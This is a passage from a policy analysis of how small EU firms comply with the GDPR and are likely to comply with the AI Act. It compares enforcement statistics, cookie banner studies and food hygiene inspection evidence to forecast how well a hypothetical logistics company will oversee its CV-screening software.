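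In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia expects barely any practical change. Firms must still work out which processing is high-risk, and many will keep records because they need an overview of their data. Organisations that must have a DPO must still keep records, except for low-risk processing that is incidental to their business, and public authorities get no relief. Roccia writes for privacy professionals, whose employers mostly have records already. A small firm that has never kept records may welcome the change more, because it will no longer be breaking this rule.

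A firm without a record of its data processing will find it harder to answer an access request, because it must first find out where it keeps the person's data.

### Access requests

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them, and if so get a copy and an explanation of how the organisation uses it. The organisation normally has one month to answer. A rejected applicant could ask the logistics company for their application file and any score the software gave them.

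noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) reports that companies failed to answer 83.5% of access requests properly. The figure comes from 121 requests connected with noyb's own cases since 2018, with at most two per company. Only 16.5% received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% received an incomplete one, and almost 30% received none. In numbers, that is about 20, 65 and 36 requests.

This figure is a poor estimate of how companies in general respond. A company that answers properly is less likely to end up in a noyb case, so the sample leans towards failures. Many of the requests also went to large technology companies, which usually have automated tools for answering them. noyb argues that people without its legal support would fare worse, which may be true against the same companies. But the figure can't be applied to a dentist or a haulier, who may get one request in several years and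 answer it by hand.

noyb published the analysis to oppose a change that the Commission has proposed in the Digital Omnibus on data. The change would limit the right of access to "data protection purposes", so that an employer could refuse a request from an employee who wanted evidence for a dispute over unpaid hours. The Commission justified it by pointing to abuse of the right. noyb replies that companies' failure to answer is the bigger problem. Its sample is good evidence that such failures happen even at companies with ample resources, but it can't show how common abuse is.

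Small firms receive some abusive requests. In one German case, a man from Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-owned optician, and then asked for his data. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First request for access may be rejected as abusive under GDPR* links the case to "GDPR hopping", in which people sign up for a service, request their data and claim compensation if the reply is late or incomplete. On 19 March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that a company may refuse even a person's first request as excessive. But the company must prove its case to a high standard, according to Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That a First Data* (2026). For most small firms, answering the request will be cheaper than gathering that proof.

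Researchers could learn much more by sending the same request to a random sample of small firms. They would first have to become customers or apply for jobs, so that each firm held some data about them that they could look for in its reply. They would still miss data they didn't know the firm had. Each test would also take weeks and use staff time at the firm. Bouhoula and colleagues' crawler covered about 97,000 websites, while noyb took eight years to accumulate 121 requests.

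## Enforcement: how often it reaches small firms and what it changes

A data protection authority can demand files that outsiders never see, but it rarely does so unless somebody complains. Suppose a driver whom the logistics company turned down asks for a copy of the application file and gets no reply. Under the GDPR, the driver's complaint would go roughly like this:

1. The driver complains to the authority, which is free and requires no lawyer.
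2. The authority checks that the matter falls within its powers. If the company had its main office in another EU country, that country's authority would normally lead the case.
3. The authority writes to the company and asks for its side. The case may end here if the company sends the file.
4. If the company stays silent, or the breach looks serious, the authority investigates. It can demand documents and enter the premises.
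5. The authority decides. It can reprimand the company, order it to answer the driver, restrict its use of data or fine it.
6. The company can appeal to a court.

The authority must tell the driver within three months how the complaint is going, and the driver can go to court if it doesn't. The decision can take much longer.

### How many cases end in a fine

On average, data protection authorities issued a fine in 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis of the EDPB's statistics. The cases include both complaints and investigations that the authorities opened themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19%. The rate was 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

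The ratio of fines to complaints doesn't measure the share of violations that authorities punish. Some complaints are unfounded, and others end without a fine because the company fixes the problem or the authority only issues an order. One fine can also settle many complaints about the same company. But the statistics leave out violations that nobody reports, which are probably most of the violations in small firms.

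noyb contrasts data protection with road traffic. In 2022 the Spanish authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines, while Spain handed out 3.7 million speeding tickets. But a speed camera measures the offence and photographs the number plate, whereas somebody has to investigate how a firm treated a job application. The comparison works better for cookie banners, which a crawler can check almost as mechanically as a camera checks speed.

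The authorities blame their workload. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, interviewed 70 of their staff across all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023, before noyb published its figure. Most interviewees said the GDPR obliges them to respond to every complaint, however petty, and that they lack the time and staff to do so. Many authorities therefore put complaints first, and some could not start investigations of their own. They also struggled to compete with private firms for lawyers and IT specialists.

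noyb is not convinced that money is the problem. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. In 2023 it had almost 37 million euros to spend and imposed 1.98 million in fines. Fines are a poor measure of an authority's output, though, since an authority that persuades a thousand firms to comply has nothing to fine them for. Whoever is right about the cause, a small firm about which nobody complains is unlikely to hear from the authority.

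### What small firms pay

European authorities imposed 4.29 billion euros in fines between 2018 and 2023. By noyb's annual averages, Ireland and Luxembourg accounted for about 84% of that, mostly from a few very large technology companies with European headquarters there. The law firm DLA Piper put the total at about 7.1 billion euros in January 2026, and Ireland's 2025 fine on TikTok alone was 530 million. These totals are almost no guide to how often small firms are fined, and the EU-wide statistics don't break fines down by firm size.

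Spain's fines give a better idea of what ordinary firms pay. The Spanish authority counted 378 fines in 2022, totalling about 20.8 million euros, of which 10 million was a single fine on Google. The others averaged just under 29,000 euros. The typical fine was probably much smaller, because fines on banks and telecoms companies raise the average. Spanish law also cuts fines by 20% for admitting the breach and another 20% for paying early, so many firms pay without contesting them.

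Since 2022, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, has had a simplified procedure for cases that raise no difficult legal question. One member of its sanctions committee can decide such a case alone. The fine can't exceed 20,000 euros, and the CNIL doesn't publish the firm's name. In 2024 the simplified procedure produced 69 of the CNIL's 87 sanctions. The procedure makes small cases worth pursuing, but nearby firms can't take a warning from a fine if they don't know who received it.

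The EDPB's guidelines on calculating fines give a rough idea of the fine the logistics company would face under the GDPR. For the more serious class of violations, the legal maximum for a firm this size is 20 million euros. A breach of medium gravity starts at 10% to 20% of the maximum, or 2 to 4 million euros. For a firm with a turnover of 2 to 10 million euros, the authority can then reduce this to between 0.3% and 2% of that amount. This gives a starting point of 6,000 to 80,000 euros, which the authority adjusts for factors such as cooperation and earlier violations.

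### Whether fines and guidance changed websites

In noyb's first survey of privacy professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same about fines on other organisations. Most small firms have no privacy professional to tell management about fines on other organisations.

Dimova and colleagues looked for the effect in what websites actually did. For 23 countries they compared the share of cookie banners with a reject option in September 2024 with two measures of the authority's activity. One was the number of cases that mention cookies in GDPRhub, a public database of decisions run by noyb. The other was whether the authority had published guidance on banners. The correlation was 0.42 for cases and 0.62 for guidance, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A selection of the countries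 shows how loose the pattern is:

| Country | Cookie cases | Fines in those cases | Guidance published | Banners with a reject option, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None listed | 2020 | 60.61% |
| Austria | 19 | None listed | 2023 | 44.44% |
| Spain | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019, 2020, 2023 | 43.24% |
| Slovakia | None listed | None listed | None listed | 42.74% |
| France | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 | 41.98% |
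| Netherlands | 14 | €1.2 million | 2019 | 25.81% |
| Poland | 2 | €40,000 | None listed | 20.25% |
| Lithuania | None listed | None listed | None listed | 14.13% |

Denmark has the highest share of banners with a reject option, but no listed fines. Slovakia's share is close to Spain's even though Slovakia has no listed cases or guidance, and Dimova and colleagues attribute this to spillover from more active countries. On average, 38% of banners had a reject option in the 13 countries with guidance, compared with 24% in the 10 without.

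Twenty-three countries are too few to tell whether guidance works better than enforcement. By a standard calculation, the plausible range for the true correlation is about 0.01 to 0.71 for cases and 0.28 to 0.82 for guidance, and these ranges overlap heavily. Leaving out France alone lowers the correlation with cases to 0.39, which is no longer statistically significant.

A larger sample wouldn't establish cause either. The countries without guidance are mostly in central and eastern Europe, and they differ from Denmark in wealth, the state of their web industry and public concern about tracking. Any of these differences could produce both a busy authority and better banners. Causation could also run the other way, if authorities publish guidance where people already care about the subject. Austria's 2023 guidance also counts the same as Dutch guidance from 2019, although it had much less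 time to take effect.

The evidence from France is stronger because it allows a comparison before and after fines. On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google 150 million euros and Facebook, now Meta, 60 million because refusing cookies was harder than accepting them. By March 2022, 16.08% more French websites had a reject option, and another 21.69% had added one by September. No similar rise had followed the CNIL's January 2020 recommendation on cookies or the end of its grace period for complying in March 2021.

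So in France the fines seem to have achieved what the guidance alone did not, though they might have achieved less if site owners had not already had guidance on what to change. The evidence has limits. The French sample included only 81 sites that had a banner throughout, so each of the two increases amounts to fewer than twenty sites. Reject buttons were also spreading in other countries in 2022, and Google announced a new banner that April. One of the paper's five authors works at the CNIL.

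If the French fines did have this effect, most of the companies that changed their banners had not been fined. That would help an authority that can't visit every small firm. But the effect may not extend to human oversight, because a site owner can copy a reject button from Google's website in an afternoon but can't copy a well-trained overseer.

### Warning letters and sweeps

In May 2021 noyb wrote to the owners of some 500 websites that used OneTrust's banner software and threatened formal complaints. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% of the sites had fixed their problems by August. But noyb announced at the time that 42% of the individual violations had been fixed, and that 82% of the companies were still breaking the rules in some way. Many owners had apparently corrected only part of the banner. Some would have changed their banners without a letter, but the campaign had no control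 group, so it is unclear how many.

In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2021), Max Maass, Alina Stöver and colleagues scanned 1.3 million websites and found that 12.7% had a privacy fault in how they used Google Analytics. For 4,754 of these sites, they randomly varied whether the owner got an email or a letter, who sent it, and whether it described the fault as a privacy or a legal problem. A control group of owners received nothing.

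| Message | Owners who fixed the fault |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 9.2% |
| Email from computer scientists about a privacy problem | 33.9% |
| All messages together | 56.6% |
| Letter from legal researchers about a breach of the law | 76.3% |

The messages were assigned at random, so they caused the difference between 9.2% and 56.6%. That is a very large effect for a letter from people who cannot fine anyone. It suggests that many owners had not known about the fault, which fits Yapp and Fairman's finding that most caterers who broke food safety rules lacked knowledge rather than goodwill. However, the fault was easy to repair, and the researchers supplied a tool to check the repair. An office manager who received a letter about supervising CV software properly would have far more work to do, and nobody outside the organisation could check the result.

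Regulators have started to send such letters in bulk. The British regulator, the ICO, enforces cookie rules similar to the EU's. In November 2023 it wrote to 53 of the country's 100 most visited websites, and by the end of January 2024, 38 had changed their banners and four more had promised to. It then extended its checks to the top 1,000 sites, and in December 2025 it reported that more than 95% met its standards. The Dutch authority warned 50 organisations about misleading banners in April 2025. It planned to monitor 10,000 websites and to contact up to 500 organisations a year.

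The British results are impressive, but they come from the regulator itself and cover some of the best-resourced websites in the country. The Dutch plan reaches lower-ranked websites, but it would monitor 10,000 sites and send 500 letters a year, so only one monitored site in twenty would get a letter in a given year. Most small firms' websites would probably not be among the 10,000.

### Who enforces the AI Act

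The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most were late. As of 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems. Another 12 were partly ready and six had named none, according to the tracker artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a country that names no authority.

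*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as of 1 September, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Only Bulgaria and Iceland still had no clear structure. About two-thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for finance, telecoms and data protection, so a small deployer may first have to find out which one is responsible. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a much higher count, citing the EU's initial list of notified bodies, which may include courts and electoral authorities.

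In Germany, for example, the law implementing the AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026. It made the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated telecoms, energy, post and railways, the main market surveillance authority. The agency's remit includes the transparency duties, the prohibited practices and certain AI systems used in education or to manage workers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It also runs a service desk that helps small firms estimate the risk level of their AI systems. If the logistics company were German, it would probably deal with the Bundesnetzagentur over its CV software.

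The law (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) lets inspectors enter business premises during working hours, access systems remotely through technical interfaces and bring in outside technicians. Anyone can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards the complaint if another authority is responsible. But a complaint carries less weight than under the GDPR, because the AI Act requires authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance work but doesn't give the rejected driver a right to a decision, or a right to go to court if the authority does nothing.

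Public bodies get more lenient treatment than companies. A German authority must normally inform a public body's supervisor and let it comment before acting against that body. The AI Act lets each country decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a municipality may face no fine for a violation that would get a company fined.

The Bundesnetzagentur has broad powers but a small staff. The Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bill behind the law, estimated that the agency needed 33.2 full-time posts for its specialist tasks and 9.8 for support. The specialists must also run the service desk and a regulatory sandbox, and coordinate with other authorities.

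Suppose the staff spend a fifth of their time checking deployers. At 1,600 hours per post, that is about 10,600 hours a year, enough for 530 checks of 20 hours each. Germany has roughly 400,000 firms with at least ten staff, and about 37% use AI, so there are roughly 150,000 deployers. At that rate, the average deployer would be checked about once in 280 years. Other German authorities share the work, and the Bundesnetzagentur will presumably concentrate on risky uses, so a firm using software that screens CVs should expect a check sooner than a firm using a text generator. Inspections would become a normal part of business only if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

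The enforcement reported so far has concerned developers. On 1 September 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes these as the first enforcement actions under powers that began in August. Ten days later a Commission spokesperson said that the Act was "fully enforced", but was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Capacity is limited even for enforcement against developers, since the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

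As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of an authority inspecting or fining a deployer under the Act. This is weak evidence that none has, because a visit to a small firm would be unlikely to make the news. The lack of reports is also to be expected, since the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, from a privacy consultancy, says that the data protection authorities usually matter more to German firms that use AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does. That is plausible for the logistics company, because its CV software processes personal data and the GDPR already applies in full.

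### What the logistics company could have to pay

The AI Act sets maximum fines in Article 99. For a large company, the maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME it is whichever is lower. The logistics company turns over 4 million euros, so the percentage always decides:

| Breach | General limits | Maximum for the logistics company |
|---|---|---|
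| Using a prohibited practice, such as emotion recognition on applicants | €35 million or 7% | €280,000 |
| Breaking the deployer duties for high-risk systems (Article 26) or the transparency duties (Article 50) | €15 million or 3% | €120,000 |
| Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €40,000 |
| Neglecting AI literacy (Article 4) | None in the Act | Depends on national law |

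The maximum fine of 120,000 euros already applies to an unlabelled deep fake in a brochure. It will apply to poor oversight of the CV software only once Article 26 binds the company, in December 2027 at the earliest and possibly much later because of the exemption for systems already on the market. The GDPR's maximum is 20 million euros, about 170 times as high, because the GDPR applies the higher of its two limits to everyone.

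The Act's list of breaches with a set fine omits Article 4, on AI literacy, Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments, and Article 86, on the right to an explanation. Breaches of these articles can still be penalised, because Article 99(1), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires member states to set penalties or other measures for any infringement, and these may include warnings. A country could therefore fine an employer for ignoring AI literacy, and a firm has to check its national law to find out whether this applies. Article 99(1) also requires countries to consider the economic viability of SMEs, and a fine for a missing training course would be hard to justify when Article 4 no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

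The rules are stricter for companies under the Commission's AI Office. The Office can fine them at the 15 million or 3% level for breaching any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. A large AI developer could therefore be fined millions for neglecting its staff's AI literacy. The logistics company can't be fined this way because it answers to its national authority.

### The expected yearly penalty

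An owner can weigh the prospect of a fine by its expected yearly penalty, which is the chance that an authority takes up a case against the firm in a given year, times the chance that the case ends in a fine, times the size of the fine. The AI Act has no enforcement record, so the middle row of this table uses the rates at which GDPR cases end in fines. The other two rows are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
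|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a case in a given year | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a case ends in a fine | 0.10% (France) | 1.3% (average) | 6.84% (Slovakia) |
| Size of the fine | €2,000 | €12,000 | €120,000 |
| Expected penalty per year | less than 1 cent | €1.56 | €821 |

In the earlier example, complying cost 4,000 euros, or 800 euros a year over five years. At that cost, complying would pay for itself only in the high scenario, which assumes a new case every ten years and the maximum fine each time. No small firm should expect that. With a fine of 12,000 euros, compliance would break even if the company would otherwise be fined once every 15 years.

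The calculation leaves out the time spent answering the authority, lawyers' fees and any compensation for the applicant, which could easily cost a small firm more than the fine. Most owners also don't reason this way, if the caterers Yapp and Fairman studied are typical. An owner who has heard of a 120,000-euro maximum may well act on that number alone, and vendors of compliance products have a strong incentive to mention it.

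Even if an authority can't make fines likely, it could still write to many firms. At one hour per letter, the 10,600 hours needed for 530 checks would let it write to 10,600 deployers a year, and to all 150,000 within about 14 years. Letters about unlabelled deep fakes could work much as they did for the Google Analytics fault, because the authority can see the breach remotely. With CV software, it would have to write without knowing whether anyone at the firm was checking the rankings.

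## How far the GDPR record carries over to AI

The case for forecasting the AI Act from the GDPR is an argument by analogy:

1. The AI Act binds many of the same firms as the GDPR.
2. Those firms are still short of people who can read a regulation.
3. The duties are similar: tell people, put someone in charge, assess the risks, keep records.
4. The regulators are similar: national authorities with far more firms than staff.
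5. So the results will be similar.

The first two premises are nearly true. Any employer handles personal data, so practically every small deployer has already had to deal with the GDPR, and a 40-person haulier has no compliance department. The third and fourth premises are weaker. The conclusion is also vague, because the GDPR's results varied. Pre-ticked boxes almost vanished from cookie banners, but most reject buttons failed when researchers clicked them. Anyone forecasting compliance with an AI duty has to specify which of these cases it resembles.

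### Lifts, toys and CV software

Under EU product-safety law, the maker of a lift or a toy must show that it is safe before selling it. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the AI Act follows this model. The vendor of the CV software must manage its risks, test its accuracy, build in logging, make human oversight possible and write the instructions. Suppliers of cookie banners had no comparable duties under the GDPR and could sell a banner without a reject button.

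This should make compliance with the AI Act better than the GDPR record suggests, at least for duties a vendor can build into its product. Shopify's merchants got a decent banner without doing anything, and the logistics company could get its logs and a standard notice for applicants the same way.

But vendors of hiring, credit and education software may certify their own compliance. The Act also leaves much of the detail to technical standards from private bodies, and authorities must presume that a vendor who follows those standards complies. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", a hard shell around a soft interior, and warn that it could be hollowed out.

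They also object that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or toys, when many are ways of making bureaucratic decisions. A well-built lift is safe for whoever presses the button, but whether a CV ranking does harm depends on the criteria the company typed in and on what the manager does with the list. The vendor can supply an override button and a manual but can't make the manager disagree with the software, so the Act's product-safety design helps least with human oversight.

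### Two forecasts about the regulators

In *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, a student paper from Stanford Law School, Zhou (2025) expects the GDPR's enforcement problems to recur under the AI Act because both laws rely on national authorities. Zhou's main example is Meta, which in 2018 began to justify personalised advertising by its contract with users instead of asking for their consent. The Irish authority accepted this in a draft decision, but other countries' authorities objected and the EDPB overruled it. Meta's fines totalled 390 million euros but came only in January 2023. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (2024), a law journal article about the Act as first proposed, also predicted enforcement problems, because the proposal relied on self-regulation and would be technically complex to enforce.

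IAPP's *Will the EU AI Act work?*, a 2024 article by one of the Act's negotiators, gives a more hopeful view of enforcement. Under the GDPR, most cases against large technology companies went through Ireland. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can act wherever a faulty product is in use, so no single country becomes a bottleneck. The article says market surveillance works "quite well in practice" but gives no figures.

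We can learn little about small deployers from Meta or the Irish bottleneck, because the logistics company answers to an authority in its own country under both laws. The company's chance of being checked depends on whether that authority has the time and skill to do it. The pessimists have the better case about time, given how few checks the Bundesnetzagentur's staff could carry out.

Even the hopeful article concedes that product inspectors' usual technical training is insufficient for high-risk AI. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the role of market surveillance authorities in identifying breaches of fundamental rights as an open question. An inspector used to testing household appliances may spot a missing manual but overlook a ranking that puts older drivers last. Countries that gave the job to their data protection authority have the opposite problem,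 since its staff may understand fundamental rights but have little experience of product inspection.

### Lost revenue and lost time

Companies made money from cookie tracking and lost revenue if their banners were honest. Hiding the reject button got more visitors to accept, which gave marketing staff the data they wanted. By contrast, nobody at the logistics company gains from a bad ranking. The company even shares some of the applicants' interest in good oversight, because it misses out on a good driver whenever the software wrongly ranks one at the bottom.

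Oversight mainly takes staff time. Suppose the company fills eight jobs a year and gets 30 applications for each, or 240 CVs. At five minutes each, reading them all takes 20 hours. If the manager reads only the software's top five for each job, the reading takes 3 hours 20 minutes, which saves 16 hours 40 minutes. Checking ten low-ranked CVs for each job, to see whether the software has missed anyone, takes another 6 hours 40 minutes. This check uses 40% of the time saved and, at 40 euros an hour, costs about 267 euros a year.

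This is not much money, but the company pays it again with every vacancy. An owner who has connected a cookie banner's reject button properly can mostly forget about it, whereas a manager has to decide each time to read CVs that the software has already rejected. The shared interest also has limits. If the software always marks down applicants over 55 but still finds eight competent drivers, the company will notice nothing wrong. These incentives probably make deliberate evasion rarer than it was with cookies, and gradual neglect more common.

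### Who can see a breach, and who can act on it

Cookie banners improved mostly because outsiders could see their faults. Regulators could count the clicks it took to refuse, and researchers could scan websites and write to the owners. Outsiders can't run a similar scan to check whether an office manager is properly overseeing an AI system. This is probably the biggest reason to expect worse results for oversight than for banners, and it makes the GDPR duties that outsiders can't easily check, such as impact assessments, a better guide.

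Organisations also comply symbolically only when they expect someone to look. Visitors and regulators see a popular website, so it puts up a consent banner even if the banner does nothing. If nobody asks about a haulier's oversight of its AI, the haulier may not produce even a token document, at least until an inspector or a large customer wants to see one. The duties to label deep fakes and to inform applicants are closer to the banner case, because the people they protect can sometimes tell when a label or notice is missing.

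Those people have weaker remedies under the AI Act. It gives complainants no right to a decision and, unlike the GDPR, it doesn't let a rejected driver sue the company. As Kaminski and Selbst point out, lawsuits also bring questions of interpretation before the EU's Court of Justice. Small firms benefit from the answers, such as the plain rule on pre-ticked boxes in Planet49, which arose from a consumer group's lawsuit. If few people can sue under the AI Act, it could take longer to learn what "competence" means in Article 26.

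Some questions will reach the courts anyway. In a dispute over automated phone bills, a court in Sofia has already asked the Court of Justice about the right to an explanation. A rejected driver can also rely on the GDPR or discrimination law.

Competitors may also put pressure on small organisations. In Lindenapotheke (2024), one German pharmacist sued another for selling medicines through Amazon without customers' valid consent to the use of their health data. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR allows countries to let competitors bring such cases. Courts have not settled whether the same applies to the AI Act's duties. A rival haulier would have good reason to object to a brochure with generated pictures of lorries that the logistics company doesn't own, but would have no way of knowing how the company reads CVs. The AI Act also allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions,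 though job applicants may not count as consumers.

### Fewer firms, with GDPR habits

The GDPR applies to nearly every firm, but the AI Act's heaviest duties apply to few small ones. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide from TRAIBER.NRW, classes most everyday uses in SMEs, such as spell checking and chatbots for standard questions, as low-risk. The guide does not count firms, and there seems to be no reliable count.

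If, as a rough guess, one in twenty of Germany's 150,000 or so deployers uses a high-risk system, limiting the estimated 530 checks a year to those 7,500 would reach each one about every 14 years. Checks spread across all deployers would reach each one about every 280 years. Zhou also thinks that the focus on risk may help authorities to direct their resources. But the authority would first have to find these firms, and it would probably need customer lists from the vendors because private deployers don't have to register.

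The small size of the group is also a disadvantage, because a duty that binds one haulier in fifty won't get as much attention as the GDPR did. In 2018 accountants and trade associations were talking about the GDPR because it affected all their clients.

Firms that already comply with the GDPR have a head start on the AI Act. Companies have given AI Act work to their GDPR teams, according to Bloomberg Government's *Europe's Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI*. A small firm has no such team, but it may have a privacy notice, a contract with its software supplier and perhaps a list of the data it holds. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) found a wide overlap between the GDPR's impact assessment and the AI Act's assessment of fundamental rights, and proposed software to reuse the GDPR assessment in the AI Act one.

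Reusing a GDPR assessment for the AI Act saves work for a municipality that thought hard about the original. A municipality that filled in a template to reach a conclusion it had already chosen can copy that conclusion into the second document. Existing routines therefore probably widen the gap between small deployers that took the GDPR seriously and those that didn't.

### Tools that change after the check

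AI products change more often than cookie banners do, and the deployer may not notice. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that gives credit advice. Three weeks after the chatbot is assessed, the team rebuilds the document collection it uses to answer questions, and its rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody reassesses it, because the underlying model is the same and the change doesn't clearly count as substantial.

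The same could happen to the CV software, so a manager who checked the rankings carefully in January would know little about them in June. This makes one-off compliance less useful than it was for cookies. Automatic updates can also fix problems for every customer at once, as Quantcast's did with its banner, but someone at the vendor has to notice the problem first.

Paul and Nandy add that an AI agent which finds, scores and recommends in under two seconds is too fast for a human to review. This is a smaller problem in hiring, where a rejection can wait until someone has reviewed it.

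G'sell (2025) argues in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* that broad laws based on principles can quickly become inadequate when technology changes fast, and that the GDPR's rules on accuracy and erasure are hard to apply to generative AI. This is a particular risk for small firms that depend on a checklist, because they can't easily tell when it has gone out of date.

### What happens in kitchens

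Food hygiene is a useful second comparison because small caterers have no more access to lawyers than small hauliers do. Yapp and Fairman found that the open-ended duty to analyse hazards confused caterers. Since 2005 the Food Standards Agency, which oversees food safety in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, has offered them *Safer food, better business*, a pack with ready-made safe methods and a diary to fill in. The pack also goes out of date slowly, because guidance such as the right temperature for a fridge hardly changes.

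Council food inspectors visit without warning. They judge how staff handle food, the state of the premises and how the business manages food safety (Food Standards Agency, *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, 2026). Since 2010, businesses have received a public rating from 0 to 5 based on these inspections. The Food Standards Agency reported that in September 2017, 67% of rated businesses had a 5 and 95% had at least a 3, which means "generally satisfactory".

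These figures are not directly comparable with the failure rates of cookie banners, because a kitchen can have several faults and still get a 3. But the ratings were related to laboratory results. *As clean as they look?* (Fleetwood, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) compared inspection scores with laboratory tests of food from the same premises a year later. In 2014–15, 21.5% of samples were unsatisfactory at premises that would have rated 0 to 2, against 15.3% at those with 3 or more. Results also worsened as inspectors' confidence in the management fell. This matters for AI because inspectors could usefully judge the quality of management on a visit, even though it is about as hard to define as the quality of oversight.

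The best evidence on what publicity adds comes from Vegeris (2015), in *The Food Hygiene Rating Scheme and the Food Hygiene Information Scheme*, which estimated how hygiene would have developed without published ratings:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rating scheme |
|---|---|
| Premises with at least a 3 | 2.0 percentage points more after one year |
| Premises with a 5 | 3.3 points more after two years |
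| Premises with a 0 or 1 | 1.9 points fewer after one year, 1.7 after two |
| Food-borne illness | No reliable estimate |

These gains are modest and came on top of existing inspections. A simpler pass-or-improve scheme in Scotland had no statistically significant effect. Owners mostly doubted that customers looked at the ratings, but many still cared about them, out of pride or to avoid the stigma of a low score.

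Displaying the rating is a simple duty that most firms carry out. IFF Research reported that in late 2025 mystery shoppers found the sticker at 72% of businesses in England, where display is voluntary, and at 90% in Northern Ireland and 94% in Wales, where it is compulsory.

The best evidence on the effect of inspection itself comes from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the regulator picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told the US Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. Inspection there changed what happened to workers, whereas most of the GDPR evidence doesn't measure effects on the people the law protects.

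Regular inspection is expensive, and even food inspections are behind schedule. *Local Authority Performance Update* (Barnhouse, 2026) reports 585,000 food premises in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In October 2025, 72,000 checks were overdue, mostly at low-risk premises, and 39,500 new businesses were waiting for their first inspection. Yet councils took formal hygiene enforcement action against 6,199 establishments in 2024/25, or about one in 94. A food business in these three countries is thus roughly three times as likely to face formal action in a given year as the average German deployer is to get any check, if the estimate for Germany is about right.

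| | Cookie banner | Small kitchen | Oversight of CV software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authority find the firms? | Yes, websites are public | Yes, food businesses must register | Not easily, since private deployers don't register |
| Can it check from a distance? | Yes | No | Documents only |
| Does someone visit regularly? | No | Yes, with a backlog | Unlikely |
| Can the public see the result? | Partly | Yes | No |

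Scarce expertise can't explain the GDPR record by itself, because small kitchens also lack expertise but comply better with their rules. They have specific instructions, and inspectors visit them. The AI Act may provide the instructions, through vendors' manuals and the Commission's guidance, but it does not provide the visits. The GDPR is therefore the closer precedent for human oversight, and small organisations will probably comply slightly less well than they did with the GDPR.

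## Telling people that AI is in use

The transparency duties are the part of the AI Act most like the cookie banner. The duties in Article 50 began to apply in August 2026, well before the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, explain in 50 pages who must tell whom what. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but a national authority would need a good reason to depart from them.

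### Who owes which notice

Under Article 50, the provider is responsible for the notices that can come with the product, such as a chatbot's greeting, and the deployer for those that depend on how it uses the system. These are typical cases for small organisations, based mostly on the Commission's examples:

| Situation | Who must tell people | How |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor types a question into a bought-in chatbot | The chatbot's provider | A greeting or label at the start of the chat |
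| An employee drafts an email with AI, checks it and sends it | Nobody, under Article 50 | – |
| A generator makes a picture | The generator's provider | A mark that software can read |
| A firm advertises with a generated picture that makes its product look better than it is | The firm | A visible label on the picture |
| An advertising agency decides by itself to make such a picture for a client | The agency | A visible label on the picture |
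| A museum's cameras sort visitors by age group | The museum | A sign at every entrance to the room |
| A municipality publishes an AI-written storm warning that nobody has checked | The municipality | A label, for example near the headline |

A small firm that outsources its advertising may therefore have no labelling duty. If the logistics company orders a brochure and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer. But if the company hires a freelancer who works under its instructions, the company is the deployer.

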